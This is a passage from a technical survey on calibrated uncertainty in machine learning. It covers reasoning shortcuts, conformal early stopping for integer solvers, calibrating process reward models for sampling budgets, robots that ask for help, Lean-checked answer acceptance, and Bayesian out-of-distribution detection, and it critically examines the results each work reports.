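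On the chest X-rays, with limits of 2 labels and 5 combinations, the sets averaged 1.8 labels with 91% coverage and 3.6 combinations with 89% coverage. Bortolotti and colleagues compare this coverage with targets of 82% and 77%, but those targets apply to the sets before revision. By the paper's theorem, the allowed miss rates of 18% and 23% add up, so the revised sets are guaranteed only about 59% coverage.

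### Right answers from wrong concepts

The network reads the even and odd digit sums so poorly because of a reasoning shortcut, in which a model gets the labels right from the wrong concepts. *BEARS Make Neuro-Symbolic Models Aware of Their Reasoning Shortcuts* (Marconato, Bortolotti and colleagues, 2024) describes a driving system that confuses pedestrians with red lights. The car must stop for both, so its decisions are correct. If a new rule let the car pass red lights in an emergency, it could fatally hit pedestrians it had mistaken for red lights.

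Shortcuts can arise whenever the training labels fit several readings of the concepts. In the MNIST-Half data set, the training sums are 0 + 0 = 0, 0 + 1 = 1, 2 + 3 = 5 and 2 + 4 = 6. A network that learns only from the sums can read the images of 2, 3 and 4 correctly, or as 3, 2 and 3, or as 4, 1 and 2. All three readings give 5 and 6 for the last two training sums, but for a new sum such as 3 + 4, the two incorrect readings give 5 and 3 instead of 7.

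Label coverage does not reveal a shortcut. If the calibration and test sums are of the same four kinds as the training sums, a network with either shortcut can produce single-sum label sets that are almost always right. Ordinary calibration measures computed on the sums don't reveal it either. On MNIST-Half, DeepProbLog got at least 90% of the sums right but only about 43% of the digits. Its expected calibration error, the average gap between confidence and accuracy, was 2% for sums and 69% for digits.

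Conformal concept sets would reveal the problem, but calibrating them requires images with known digits. Engineers often lack these, which is why they train on sums. When such images are available, calibration shows that the network often gives the true digit a probability near zero. The threshold must then be so loose that the sets include almost every digit, as with the 100 pairs in the table.

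### A diverse ensemble of concept readings

BEARS tries to make the network uncertain about the affected concepts without using any concept labels. It trains an ensemble one member at a time. Member t maximizes

log p_t(y | x) + γ₁ KL(p_t ‖ p̄_t) + γ₂ H(p_t),

where y is the label, p_t in the other two terms is the member's distribution over concepts, p̄_t is the average of these distributions over all members so far, including the new one, and H is entropy. The first term rewards correct labels, the second rewards reading the concepts differently from earlier members, and the third discourages overconfidence.

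If three ensemble members each learned a different one of the three readings of MNIST-Half, one would read an image of a 2 as 2, another as 3 and the third as 4, so each answer would get an average probability of one third. All three would still read a 0 as 0. The program has to apply the addition rule to each member's predictions before averaging. If it averaged the digit probabilities first and treated the two digits as independent, the correct sum for 2 + 3 would get a probability of only one third, even though every member computes it correctly.

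The table shows the expected calibration error for concepts when Marconato and colleagues applied several methods to DeepProbLog. BDD-OIA is a set of real driving images whose concepts include pedestrians and traffic lights.

| Method | MNIST-Half, familiar sums | MNIST-Half, new sums | BDD-OIA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single network | 69% | 87% | 84% |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 69% | 86% | 83% |
| Laplace approximation | 65% | 82% | 85% |
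| Ordinary ensemble | 64% | 77% | 79% |
| BEARS | 37% | 38% | 58% |

The ordinary ensemble did little better than one network, probably because its members often learned the same shortcut. BEARS stayed confident about the digit 0, which no shortcut affects, so it did not reduce the calibration error just by lowering confidence everywhere. But it raised the calibration error for familiar sums from 2% to 9%, and its 58% error on the driving images is still very high.

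BEARS used five networks for the digits and 20 for the driving images. A training batch for the fifth digit network took 0.073 seconds, compared with 0.011 for a network trained alone, because the program also compares each new member with the earlier ones. In theory, the ensemble may need as many members as there are readings that fit the labels. MNIST-Half has only three such readings, but the even and odd digit sums have 49, and the driving data have far too many to cover. If every member learns the same wrong reading of a concept, the ensemble will be confidently wrong about it. The weights γ₁ and γ₂ also need careful tuning, because the members all learn the same shortcut if the weights are too low and may predict the labels poorly if they are too high.

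A BEARS ensemble could also make conformal concept sets more useful. In the three-member example, the correct pair for 2 + 3 gets a probability of one third instead of nearly zero, so a set of three pairs could include it. Bortolotti and colleagues note that COCOCO can run on top of such ensembles, but their main experiments don't test this combination.

The ensemble's uncertainty can also help an engineer decide which concepts to label. In an experiment with colored shapes, Marconato and colleagues asked for the true color and shape of the objects about which BEARS was most uncertain. After 50 requests, more than 90% of the concepts were correct, compared with about 75% when they chose objects at random or by a single network's uncertainty. However, calibrating a conformal concept set would need a separate random sample of labeled objects, because objects chosen this way are not exchangeable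 with new ones.

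## Deciding how long to search and when to abstain

A program can also use reliability estimates to decide when to stop searching and whether to give an answer. For these decisions, the program has to compare an estimate with a fixed threshold, such as a 95% chance of success, so ranking the options well is not enough.

### Stopping an integer-programming solver early

Branch and bound often finds the best solution long before it can prove that no better one exists. Clarke and Stellato (2026), in *Conformal Prediction for Early Stopping in Mixed Integer Optimization*, give an example from electricity transmission in which the solver found the optimal solution after about 57 seconds but ran for almost 120, spending the remaining time raising its lower bound.

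Let U be the cost of the best solution so far, L the solver's lower bound and z* the optimal cost. A solver normally stops when (U − L)/|L| falls below a tolerance. The true gap, (U − z*)/|z*|, can be much smaller, but z* is unknown until the solver finishes. If U is 1,000.5, L is 960 and z* is 1,000, the solution is 0.05% worse than the optimum, but the solver can certify only that it is within 4.2%.

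Clarke and Stellato train a recurrent network, which processes a run step by step, to predict U − z*. Its inputs are the two bounds, their recent averages, the elapsed time and the number of nodes explored. The prediction always lies between 0 and U − L, so it falls to zero as the bounds meet.

Stopping as soon as the predicted gap drops below 0.1% would be risky, because the program checks the prediction hundreds of times per run and a single low value could end the search too early. The method therefore gives each calibration problem one score, the lowest prediction that the network makes before the solver's solution comes within 0.1% of the optimum. Any stopping threshold below this score would have let the solver run long enough. With 100 calibration problems, the threshold is the fifth-lowest score. The search on a new problem from the same source then ends within 0.1% of the optimum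 with probability at least 96/101, or about 95%. As in the guarantee for A*, each score covers a whole run, so the number of checks does not weaken the guarantee.

The table shows the results on six families of problems. The times are for Gurobi, a commercial solver, and the last column is for a second one, COPT.

| Problem family | Full solve | Early stopping | Time saved | Within 0.1%, Gurobi | Within 0.1%, COPT |
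|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facility location | 15.6 s | 3.7 s | 76% | 98% | 100% |
| Transmission switching | 431.8 s | 96.2 s | 78% | 96% | 79% |
| Freight consolidation | 245.2 s | 83.9 s | 66% | 96% | 80% |
| Minimum vertex cover | 126.7 s | 14.3 s | 89% | 88% | 98% |
| Maximum independent set | 221.0 s | 11.7 s | 95% | 97% | 91% |
| Generalized independent set | 37.0 s | 34.0 s | 8% | 96% | 85% |

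The method saved more than 60% of the time on five families. Clarke and Stellato attribute the small saving on the sixth to the solver, which closes the gap soon after finding a good solution. But Gurobi found the best solution to these problems after 19 seconds on average, so a perfect predictor could have saved about half the time. The network was also less accurate on this family. When the solver already had the optimal solution, the predicted gap averaged 0.85%, compared with at most 0.15% in the other families.

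Coverage sometimes fell short of 95%. The 88% for vertex cover could be bad luck, since the chance that at least one of six families does this badly is nearly 20%. COPT's 80% on freight consolidation is too low to be bad luck, because its probability would be below 0.1% if the theorem's conditions held. Part of the shortfall may come from the way the program sets the threshold. In a separate test with 20 calibration problems, using the lowest score would guarantee 95% coverage, but average coverage over four families was 90%, about what the second-lowest score would give. The program may therefore have used an ordinary 5% quantile without the correction for small samples. With 100 problems, omitting the correction lowers coverage by only about one percentage point, so COPT's results must have another cause. One possibility is that the load on the machines differed between the calibration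 and test runs, which would matter because elapsed time is an input to the network.

The user gives up the solver's proof that the solution is within 0.1% of the optimum. About one solution in twenty may miss this target, and the user cannot tell which. The lower bound remains valid, so the solver can still certify a much larger gap. When Gurobi found the optimal solution, the certified gap averaged 1.9% for maximum independent set and 20% for generalized independent set.

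Simpler stopping rules sometimes did as well as the network. One rule replaces the predicted gap with the fall in U over the last five seconds and uses the same calibration. It took 10.0 seconds on vertex cover, where the network took 14.3, but 208 seconds on maximum independent set, where the network took 11.7. On transmission switching, Gurobi with its tolerance raised to 1% took 74 seconds, compared with 96 for the network. Its solutions were practically optimal, and it proved that they were within 1% of the optimum. A looser tolerance is therefore worth trying before a network.

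The method also requires 900 complete solves for training and calibration. The time saved offsets these solves after about 950 new problems for maximum independent set and about 11,000 for generalized independent set. The method cannot be used for problems that the solver cannot finish, because their true gaps are unknown.

### Sampling budgets for language-model reasoning

A language model's reasoning has no lower bound that could show when to stop. A common approach, best-of-N, generates N complete solutions and returns the one with the highest PRM score. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, all N fail with probability (1 − p)^N. For at least one success with probability C, N must be at least

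log(1 − C) / log(1 − p).

*Know What You Don't Know* (Park, Greenewald and colleagues, 2025) uses this formula to give hard problems more attempts than easy ones. If C is 0.95 and p is 0.2, the program needs 14 attempts. If the PRM overestimates p as 0.5, the program makes only 5, and the chance that at least one succeeds is 67%.

To check how accurate PRM scores are, Park and colleagues had six language models each write eight solutions to every question, then complete each partial solution eight more times. The share of correct completions is an estimate of p. The PRMs tended to overestimate p, especially for weaker language models and for AIME, a set of competition problems harder than those in MATH500. One likely reason is the kind of mismatch that Qiao and colleagues measured, since a PRM's input does not specify which language model will finish the solution.

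Standard calibration methods, such as temperature scaling, apply one correction curve to all scores, and they worked poorly on AIME. Park and colleagues instead fine-tune a small part of the PRM on 500 questions from the MATH training set, so the correction can depend on the text. The fine-tuned PRM outputs the 10%, 50% and 90% quantiles of p. The 10% quantile sets the number of attempts, with C = 0.99 and a maximum of 64.

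The table gives results for four of the six models. The Brier score here is the average squared difference between the predicted and measured success rates, so lower is better.

| Language model | Brier score on MATH500, before and after | Brier score on AIME, before and after | MATH500 accuracy, 64 attempts | MATH500 accuracy, adaptive | Share of attempts used |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 0.241, 0.069 | 0.194, 0.003 | 47.6% | 46.2% | 64% |
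| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.205, 0.121 | 0.227, 0.041 | 64.4% | 62.2% | 36% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 0.101, 0.082 | 0.289, 0.072 | 85.4% | 83.7% | 23% |
| R1-Qwen-7B | 0.148, 0.083 | 0.414, 0.069 | 86.4% | 85.7% | 31% |

On MATH500, the adaptive method lost one or two percentage points of accuracy while using 23% to 64% of the attempts. With the original scores, the program made only about one attempt per question, because the PRM gave nearly every question a success probability of almost 1 before the language model had written anything.

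On AIME, the adaptive method used 91% to 100% of the 64 attempts, so it saved little. With C = 0.99, any estimate below about 0.07 requires all 64. The large improvements in Brier score are also less impressive than they look, because Llama-3.2-1B solves only 0.4% of these problems per attempt, and a PRM that always predicted zero would score almost perfectly for that model.

Park and colleagues also used the estimates to set the width of a beam search. With the model R1-Llama-8B, an ordinary beam search solved 70.2% of MATH500, while an adaptive one solved 85.4% and generated only 40% as much. Narrower beams may have helped by giving the PRM fewer bad candidates to overrate, but the researchers ran each beam search experiment only once.

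### What the theorem assumes about partial solutions

The paper gives a conformal guarantee that best-of-N succeeds with probability at least C(1 − β̃), where β̃ is a limit on how often the low estimate exceeds the true p. With C = 0.99 and β̃ = 0.1, this bound would be 89%. The proof relies on conformalised quantile regression, which subtracts a margin computed on held-out examples, but the experiments use the 10% quantile without this margin. The theorem allows for this by letting β̃ exceed 0.1, but it doesn't give the value, so the 89% does not apply to the experiments. The theorem also assumes an unlimited number of attempts and a PRM that always picks a correct solution if there is one.

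The theorem also requires exchangeable examples, each consisting of a partial solution and its success probability. The calibration data contain many partial solutions to the same question, which share its difficulty, so a partial solution to a new question is not exchangeable with them. Drawing one partial solution at random from each held-out question would make the examples exchangeable with a random partial solution to a new question of the same kind. They would still not be exchangeable with partial solutions from beam search, which favors high scores, or from AIME, whose questions come from a different source.

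The measured success probabilities are also noisy. If p is 0.2, all eight completions fail 17% of the time, and the training data then contain a probability of zero. This noise probably makes the low quantile more conservative.

### Predicting every quantile

A network that predicts quantiles separately can make the 20% quantile lower than the 10% quantile, which is impossible for a real distribution. Its quantile levels also have to be fixed before training. *Distributional Process Reward Models* (Ma, Hadfield-Menell and Greenewald, 2026) avoids both problems with optimal transport, which turns one distribution into another while moving probability as little as possible. For distributions over single numbers, this preserves order, so each quantile of the first distribution maps to the same quantile of the second. The network represents this mapping as the slope of a convex function. Such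 a slope never decreases, so the quantiles cannot cross, and the program can compute the quantile at any level after training.

A full distribution over p also gives a better budget than the average alone. Suppose p is equally likely to be 0.1 or 0.5, and C is 0.95. The formula gives 9 attempts if p is set to its average, 0.3. Ma and colleagues instead average the chance of success over the distribution, which gives 22 attempts. The extra attempts are for the case in which p is 0.1.

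With the PRM that Park and colleagues mainly used, optimal transport lowered the Brier score by an average of 44% on MATH500 and 66% on AIME, compared with 25% and 47% for quantile regression. This does not show that optimal transport is better than Park and colleagues' method, because the quantile regression here trained only one linear layer and left the rest of the PRM unchanged. The two papers' Brier scores before calibration also differ. For R1-Qwen-7B on AIME, for example, they were 0.41 and 0.72. Ma and colleagues' MATH500 figures were also computed partly on questions from the training data.

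Calibrating another PRM, Shepherd, made its AIME estimates worse, raising the Brier score by 52% with optimal transport and by 62% with quantile regression. Neither version adds a conformal margin, so no theorem limits such errors.

### Merging proof states

*Probabilistic Proof State Compression*, a 2024 workshop paper by Rahim and Rahim, aims to shorten proof searches by using conformal intervals to group proof states by predicted probability. In preliminary tests on miniF2F, the prover had a similar success rate with 75% fewer passes and 23% less running time. If the rest of the work took the same time as before, the passes took only about 31% of the original running time, though the grouping itself may have added some time.

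The abstract describes the method as keeping "statistical proof guarantees" but gives no coverage level, calibration set or exchangeability condition. Lean's checks already rule out false proofs, so the useful guarantee would be that grouping rarely removes the only path to a proof. Grouping could remove that path if a provable goal and an unprovable one fell into the same group and the search kept only the unprovable one. To limit that risk, the engineer would need to calibrate on whole theorems rather than single proof states.

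### Asking a person for help

When more search is unlikely to help, a program can ask a person instead. *Robots That Ask For Help* (Ren, Dixit and colleagues, 2023) introduced KnowNo, a method for robots whose plans come from a language model. If someone asks a robot to put "the bowl" in the microwave and there is a metal bowl and a plastic one, the robot should ask which one they mean.

At each step, the language model lists four possible actions, and the program adds a fifth option, "an option not listed here". The model assigns a probability to each option, and the program uses a conformal threshold to decide which ones to keep. If only one remains, the robot carries it out. Otherwise, it shows the remaining options to a person, who picks one or stops the robot if the right action is missing.

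KnowNo calibrates on whole plans because the robot's actions affect what it encounters next. A calibration plan's score is the lowest probability the model gives the correct option at any step. If a new plan's score is above the threshold, the correct option stays in the prediction set at every step. As long as the robot has chosen correctly so far, it faces the same situation as in a calibration plan, so its choices don't break exchangeability.

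Ren and colleagues used 400 calibration scenarios to choose the threshold so that coverage would reach the target with 99% confidence. For a 75% target, this means calibrating to about 80%. In 50 trials with a robot arm sorting toy food, 76% of the plans were correct, compared with 41% when the robot never asked for help. But the robot asked for help in 92% of the trials and at 58% of the steps. A simpler method, which keeps adding options until their probabilities reach a chosen total, needed help at 72% of the steps for the same success rate.

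With a worse language model, the robot asks for help more often but still meets its target for correct plans. In a kitchen task with a target of 85% correct plans, GPT-3.5 favored the options labelled D and E regardless of their content. Its plans were still correct 87% of the time, but it needed help in 86% of cases, compared with 67% for Google's PaLM 2. The guarantee applies only to the plan and assumes that the person answers correctly. With PaLM 2, the plan was correct in 87% of the kitchen trials, but the robot completed only 76% of the tasks.

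KnowNo's guarantee also doesn't limit the error rate of the decisions the robot makes alone. In the sorting test, the robot acted without help in only 8% of the trials. All of those trials could have failed without bringing the overall success rate below 75%.

### Accepting answers backed by Lean

*Risk-Controlled Lean-as-Judge for Natural-Language Mathematical Reasoning* (Bourigault, Ji and colleagues, 2026) presents CovCal, a method that limits the error rate among the answers a program accepts. CovCal uses Lean to check answers to problems written in ordinary language. One language model writes 32 solutions to each problem, and the program groups them by final answer, counting 1/2 and 0.5 as the same. A second model translates the problem into Lean with each of the four most common answers, and standard tactics try to prove the resulting statements.

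CovCal accepts a proved answer only if three quantities exceed calibrated thresholds. Two measure the share of solutions whose answers Lean could read or prove. The third is the margin, which is the share of solutions with the proved answer minus the share with the most common unproved answer. If 20 of the 32 solutions give the proved answer and 8 give the most common unproved answer, the margin is 12/32, or 0.375.

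Among 378 problems from MATH500, the proved answer was correct for 98% of the 85 with a margin of at least 0.5, but for only one of the ten with a negative margin. However, a margin of at least 0.5 means that at least half the solutions support the answer, so this difference partly reflects the vote rather than the proof.

To certify the thresholds, CovCal counts the errors among accepted calibration answers and computes an upper limit on the error rate from the binomial distribution. The target was an error rate of at most 15%, with 95% confidence. Certifying one fixed set of thresholds requires at least 19 accepted answers, even if none are wrong. CovCal tries 125 combinations of thresholds and divides the 5% risk of a wrong certificate among them, which raises the minimum to 49.

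With a general 7-billion-parameter model as the translator, Lean proved an answer for only 28% of the problems, or about 42 of the 151 in a typical calibration set. CovCal could not certify thresholds in any of 20 random splits of the data. When the thresholds were chosen on separate problems and tested only once, they were certified in 12 of the splits. With Goedel-Prover-V2-8B, a model trained for Lean, Lean proved an answer for 79% of the problems. CovCal then certified thresholds in 17 of the 20 splits, even when it tested all 125 combinations of thresholds, and accepted about 48% of test problems with 98% accuracy.

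A majority vote was correct for 91% of all problems. A rule that abstained when the vote was too divided, without using Lean, answered 89% of problems with 97% accuracy. It accepted nearly twice as many answers as CovCal at about the same accuracy, and the same binomial bound could certify it. Lean may be more useful where the most common answer is often wrong, but these experiments do not test that.

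### Errors in translating the problem

An accepted answer can be right even if its proof is irrelevant to the problem. One of the problems had the answer 129, and its translation stated that some number n is greater than 125 and equal to 129. Lean can prove this, but it could also prove the same statement with 130 in place of 129. Other translations stated only that a number equals itself. Bourigault and colleagues estimate from a manual check of 45 examples that only about 43% of the proved statements express the original problem. This figure is rough because only one person checked the examples, and some kinds of statement had as few as six.

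Lean cannot detect such errors. CovCal's certificate accounts for them if they cause the program to accept a wrong answer, since calibration compares accepted answers with the correct ones. The certificate does not guarantee that the proof is about the right problem.

Translation failures also explain most of the missing proofs. Of 1,403 answers, 53% never became a usable Lean statement, and 18% became a statement that Lean rejected as badly formed. Another 19% became valid statements that the tactics could not prove, and 10% ended in a proof. A missing proof is therefore weak evidence that an answer is wrong, and CovCal treats answers without a proof as undecided.

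In *Grammars of Formal Uncertainty*, Ganguly, Singh and colleagues (2025) looked for ways to detect translation errors directly. Five language models translated reasoning problems into SMT-LIB, a formal language for automatic solvers, and the solver Z3 worked out the answers. Compared with answering in ordinary language, the change in accuracy ranged from +34.8% on ProofWriter, a set of logic puzzles, to −44.5% on FOLIO, another set. The entropy of the models' token probabilities, a common measure of uncertainty, did not identify the errors.

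Comparing the structure of several translations worked better. One of the paper's examples is the sentence "Everyone who studies math or physics and works hard will succeed." Hard work could be a condition for both groups or only for those who study physics, and the two readings have different logical structures. The method samples several translations, breaks each into grammar rules, and estimates how often the language model uses each rule. The entropy of a choice between rules is zero if all five translations use the same rule, and 0.97 bits if three use one rule and two use another.

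On logic tasks, a measure of this kind gave the wrong answer a higher uncertainty in more than 93% of random pairs of one wrong and one right answer. The best measure varied between tasks, so Ganguly and colleagues combined several. Abstaining on the most uncertain answers then reduced the error rate by 14% to 100%, depending on the task, but the method has no conformal guarantee. Like an ensemble, it cannot detect a mistake that all the samples share.

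## Whether Bayesian estimates rise on unfamiliar inputs

Abstaining when the guiding network's uncertainty is high protects a program on unfamiliar problems only if the uncertainty rises on those problems. Bayesian neural networks are usually expected to meet this condition because training data constrain their outputs mainly near the data. Farther away, weight settings that fit the data equally well should disagree, making the epistemic variance high. *Uncertainty-Based Out-of-Distribution Detection in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2019) proposed a detector for value functions on this basis, citing work in which epistemic uncertainty was roughly inversely proportional to the density of the training data. This relation depends on the prior and can fail for common networks.

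### Measuring detection

Suppose a guide's epistemic variance is 1, 2, 3 and 6 on four familiar states, and 2.5, 4, 5 and 8 on four unfamiliar ones. The unfamiliar state has the higher variance in 12 of the 16 possible pairs of one familiar and one unfamiliar state. That share, 0.75, is the AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). Random scores have an AUROC of 0.5 on average, and scores that are higher on every unfamiliar state than on any familiar one have an AUROC of 1.

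A program that acts on the variance also needs a threshold. The threshold must be below 2.5 to flag all four unfamiliar states, but it then also flags two of the four familiar ones, a false-alarm rate of 50%. A threshold high enough to let all the familiar states pass misses three of the four unfamiliar ones, or 75%. Many researchers report the share of unfamiliar inputs that a detector misses when it lets 95% of familiar ones pass. Others report the false-alarm rate when it catches 95% of unfamiliar inputs. Both figures are called FPR95, so they are easy to confuse.

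### How the prior decides where uncertainty grows

*Are Bayesian neural networks intrinsically good at out-of-distribution detection?* (Henning, D'Angelo and Grewe, 2021) gives a minimal counterexample to the expectation that Bayesian uncertainty rises on unfamiliar inputs. A model allows only two functions, one of them correct, which differ everywhere. Once the data have ruled out the wrong one, the model has no uncertainty about any input, however far from the data. For instance, a model might allow a heuristic to be only 1.5 times or twice the Manhattan distance. A few solved 15-puzzles could settle which is correct, and the model would then have no uncertainty about 24-puzzles either.

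Neural networks can represent far more functions, but their priors still favor some over others. D'Angelo and Henning (2021), in *On out-of-distribution detection with Bayesian neural networks*, studied this preference in networks with infinitely wide layers. With suitable priors on the weights, the outputs of such a network form a Gaussian process, which means that the outputs for any set of inputs have a joint Gaussian distribution. Its kernel, k(x, x′), is the covariance between the outputs at x and x′ before training. After one noise-free observation at x₁, the variance at x is

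k(x, x) − k(x, x₁)² / k(x₁, x₁).

The first term is the prior variance at x, and the second is how much the observation reduces it. Uncertainty rises away from the data if the prior variance is the same everywhere and the covariance falls with distance.

The radial basis function (RBF) kernel, exp(−d²/2l²), where d is the distance between two inputs and l sets the scale, meets both conditions. Its prior variance is 1 everywhere. With l = 1, one observation reduces the variance to 0.22 at a distance of 0.5 but has almost no effect at a distance of 3.

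Many networks use ReLU units, which replace negative values with zero and leave positive ones unchanged. Their prior variance depends on the size of the input. For a network with two inputs, one hidden layer and the paper's usual prior, the kernel formula gives

k(x, x) = 1.5 + |x|²/4,

where |x| is the distance from the origin. Before seeing any data, the network is therefore much more certain at the origin, where the variance is 1.5, than at a distance of 8.5, where it is 19.6. D'Angelo and Henning also found that the covariance between two outputs did not track the distance between the inputs, so the part that the data remove need not follow the data either.

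### Exact inference and Monte Carlo tests

D'Angelo and Henning placed training points on two concentric rings, with radii of 3 to 4 and 8 to 9. Uncertainty was high in the empty center and in the gap between the rings with an RBF kernel, but not with ReLU networks. The calculation for infinite width is exact, so a poor approximation of the posterior cannot explain the difference.

Real networks have layers of finite width, so the researchers also sampled small networks with Hamiltonian Monte Carlo. Even at moderate widths, the uncertainty resembled that of the infinite network. Changing the prior on the weights could drastically alter the uncertainty far from the data while the network still fit the training points well. Networks with cosine or RBF units behaved much more like the RBF kernel, which suggests that an engineer could design a network to detect unfamiliar inputs.

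These tests had one or two inputs, and the advantage of the RBF kernel did not carry over to images. In another test with exact inference, each model learned from 1,000 examples to tell two handwritten digits apart, then had to detect the other eight digits or pictures of clothing. The infinite ReLU network had an AUROC of 0.88 on the other digits and 0.995 on clothing, while an RBF kernel had 0.89 and 0.98. D'Angelo and Henning explain that distance between raw pixels is a poor measure of similarity, so some unfamiliar images are closer to the training images than familiar test images are. The experiments show that Bayesian inference does not guarantee detection, but not that it usually fails, since the ReLU network detected clothing almost perfectly.

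### Generalization against detection

D'Angelo and Henning also argue that the knowledge that helps a model generalize can stop it from detecting unfamiliar inputs. They fitted 35 noisy points from a sine wave twice, once with an RBF kernel and once with a kernel that assumes a repeating pattern. The second kernel had about half the test error (0.014 against 0.029), but its uncertainty stayed low far outside the range of the data.

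Low uncertainty on unfamiliar inputs may not be a fault in a search, which needs the uncertainty to be high where the guiding network is wrong, not wherever the input is new. If the pattern really repeats, the confident predictions are right, and flagging them would waste effort. The low uncertainty does harm only where the pattern doesn't repeat as assumed.

Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, make the broader objection that a classifier learns only what it needs to separate its own classes, so it may discard whatever would identify a new one. They trained a network on images of airplanes, cats and trucks and tested it on images of dogs. The network's internal representations of dogs overlapped heavily with those of cats, and a detector based on distances between representations had an AUROC of 0.54, barely better than chance.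 An ensemble could fail in the same way if all its members discarded the same information.

They also argue that epistemic uncertainty becomes less useful as familiar data accumulate, because the posterior narrows and its samples stop disagreeing. In their experiment, a Bayesian last layer learned to separate airplanes, dogs and trucks using fixed features from a pretrained network. With more training data, it became worse at detecting unfamiliar inputs, and its performance approached that of an ordinary network. But fixed features make this outcome more likely, since enough data can determine every weight in a single layer. In a full network, as D'Angelo and Henning note, samples may still disagree outside the range of the training data, even with unlimited data.

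### Small training sets

If more data weaken the Bayesian advantage, the advantage should be largest when data are scarce. Raina and Schmah (2025) tested this in *Out-of-Distribution Detection from Small Training Sets using Bayesian Neural Network Classifiers*, using at most 5,000 training images. They trained mean-field variational networks, drew 500 weight settings from each, and compared them with ordinary networks of the same design. The familiar images were either handwritten digits from MNIST or photographs from CIFAR-10, and they tested each network on four sets of unfamiliar images.

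The comparison uses entropy, which is highest when a prediction is spread evenly over the classes. An ordinary network makes one prediction, and its entropy is the score. For a Bayesian network, predictive entropy is the entropy of the average of its sampled predictions, which includes both aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty. Subtracting the average entropy of the sampled predictions gives the mutual information, which measures only the epistemic part and is zero when all the sampled predictions agree.

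The table averages the results over the four unfamiliar sets. False alarms are familiar images flagged when the detector catches 95% of unfamiliar ones.

| Training images | Accuracy, ordinary and Bayesian | AUROC, ordinary entropy | AUROC, predictive entropy | AUROC, mutual information | False alarms, in the same order |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 digits | 84%, 93% | 0.47 | 0.86 | 0.87 | 93%, 46%, 38% |
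| 1,000 digits | 88%, 95% | 0.73 | 0.92 | 0.90 | 74%, 30%, 33% |
| 5,000 digits | 97%, 98% | 0.79 | 0.96 | 0.95 | 65%, 17%, 17% |
| 5,000 photographs | 86%, 88% | 0.90 | 0.91 | 0.69 | 34%, 33%, 50% |

With 500 or 1,000 digits, the Bayesian networks were also much more accurate classifiers, which could account for some of their lead. That explanation is weaker at 5,000 digits, where accuracy was nearly equal but the Bayesian networks still had a false-alarm rate of 17%, compared with 65% for the ordinary network. However, the study compared a single ordinary network with the average of 500 Bayesian samples. It did not test an ensemble of ordinary networks, which might have done as well.

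The advantage almost disappeared on photographs, where both kinds of network started from weights pretrained on a much larger image collection. Mutual information did worst there, which Raina and Schmah attribute to a prior too simple to represent epistemic uncertainty well. Scores based on the networks' raw outputs, before conversion to probabilities, usually worked better. With 1,000 digits, the best of these scores gave 20% false alarms, compared with 45% for its non-Bayesian version. With photographs, the rates were 28% and 33%.

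As the number of digit images grew from 500 to 5,000, the advantage of the Bayesian estimates over ordinary entropy shrank, but detection by mutual information kept improving. Li and colleagues instead observed a decline with a single Bayesian layer. Perhaps 5,000 images are too few for a full network's posterior to become very narrow. Even the best false-alarm rate in the table, 17%, would be a nuisance in search because it would produce 1,700 needless warnings over 10,000 familiar states.

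### Larger benchmarks

In *probly*, Hofman, Damke and colleagues (November 2026) compared 23 methods on full-sized image data sets. The table shows the AUROC for several of them. "Near" images resemble the training classes more than "far" images do. ImageNet is a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes.

| Method | CIFAR-10, near | CIFAR-10, far | ImageNet, near | ImageNet, far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
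| Single network | 0.872 | 0.912 | 0.777 | 0.779 |
| Single network, temperature scaling | 0.874 | 0.919 | 0.788 | 0.803 |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 0.838 | 0.894 | 0.773 | 0.780 |
| Bayesian neural network | 0.828 | 0.835 | 0.748 | 0.778 |
| Laplace approximation | 0.868 | 0.901 | 0.785 | 0.821 |
| Ensemble | 0.901 | 0.928 | 0.783 | 0.820 |
| Credal wrapper | 0.918 | 0.952 | 0.800 | 0.828 |

Dropout and the Bayesian network did no better than a single network, and on CIFAR-10 they did clearly worse. The ensemble improved detection slightly in every column. On far ImageNet images, temperature scaling, which adjusts a single network's confidence with one constant, achieved more than half of the ensemble's gain. The credal wrapper, which turns an ensemble's predictions into a set of plausible probability distributions, did best of the methods shown.

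The gains on ImageNet may be small partly because the networks all started from the same pretrained weights, which limits how much ensemble members can differ. On CIFAR-10, where the networks were trained from scratch, the ensemble's lead on near images was larger. An ensemble of process reward models built from one pretrained language model would have the same limitation.

The survey by Gillis and Trappenberg rates ensembles high for detecting unfamiliar inputs, and rates dropout and variational networks as clearly better than a single network's confidence. These newer results support the rating for ensembles but not the other two.

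How a program summarizes disagreement also matters. One measure counts only disagreement about the most likely class, so it is zero whenever every member ranks the same class first. For dropout on near CIFAR-10 images, switching from mutual information to this measure lowered the AUROC from 0.84 to 0.61. *Uncertainty Quantification for Machine Learning* (2025) also found mutual information the most reliable of three epistemic measures on CIFAR-10. A theorem prover should therefore compare the full probabilities that ensemble members give to tactics, not just check whether they rank the same tactic first.

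Dropout can even produce less spread on unfamiliar inputs than on familiar ones. By the formula given earlier for a linear output, dropout variance grows with the square of the activations, so an input that activates every unit half as strongly gets a quarter of the variance. Nguyen, Lu and colleagues (2022), in *Out of Distribution Data Detection Using Dropout Bayesian Neural Networks*, observed something like this in a network trained on digits. Its last-layer outputs were closer together across dropout passes for letters than for digits. When they compared only the directions of the output vectors, ignoring length, the outputs for letters were more spread out than those for digits, as expected.

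### Puzzles, formulas and proof states

An unfamiliar proof state may contain only symbols that the guide has seen thousands of times, so it may be much closer to the training data than a picture of a shirt is to a handwritten digit. The closest image test uses new classes chosen for their resemblance to ImageNet's, and the ensemble of Hofman and colleagues had an AUROC of only 0.72 on it. Li and colleagues tested an ordinary language model trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another. With an uncertainty threshold that let 95% of familiar sentence pairs pass, the model failed to flag more than 90% of the pairs from two other data sets. One of those sets poses the same task, though, so the model may have been right about many of the pairs it failed to flag.

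A 15-puzzle state can be encoded as a vector x with one entry for each combination of cell and tile, equal to 1 if the tile is in that cell and 0 otherwise. Every state then has the same |x|, and therefore the same prior variance. Under the kernel formula for an infinitely wide, fully connected ReLU network, the covariance between two states depends only on how many cells match. If the solved board is the only training state, a board one move away matches it in 14 of 16 cells. So does a board with tiles 14 and 15 swapped, which can never be solved. Both boards get the same variance, even though an estimate of 1 move would be right only for the first.

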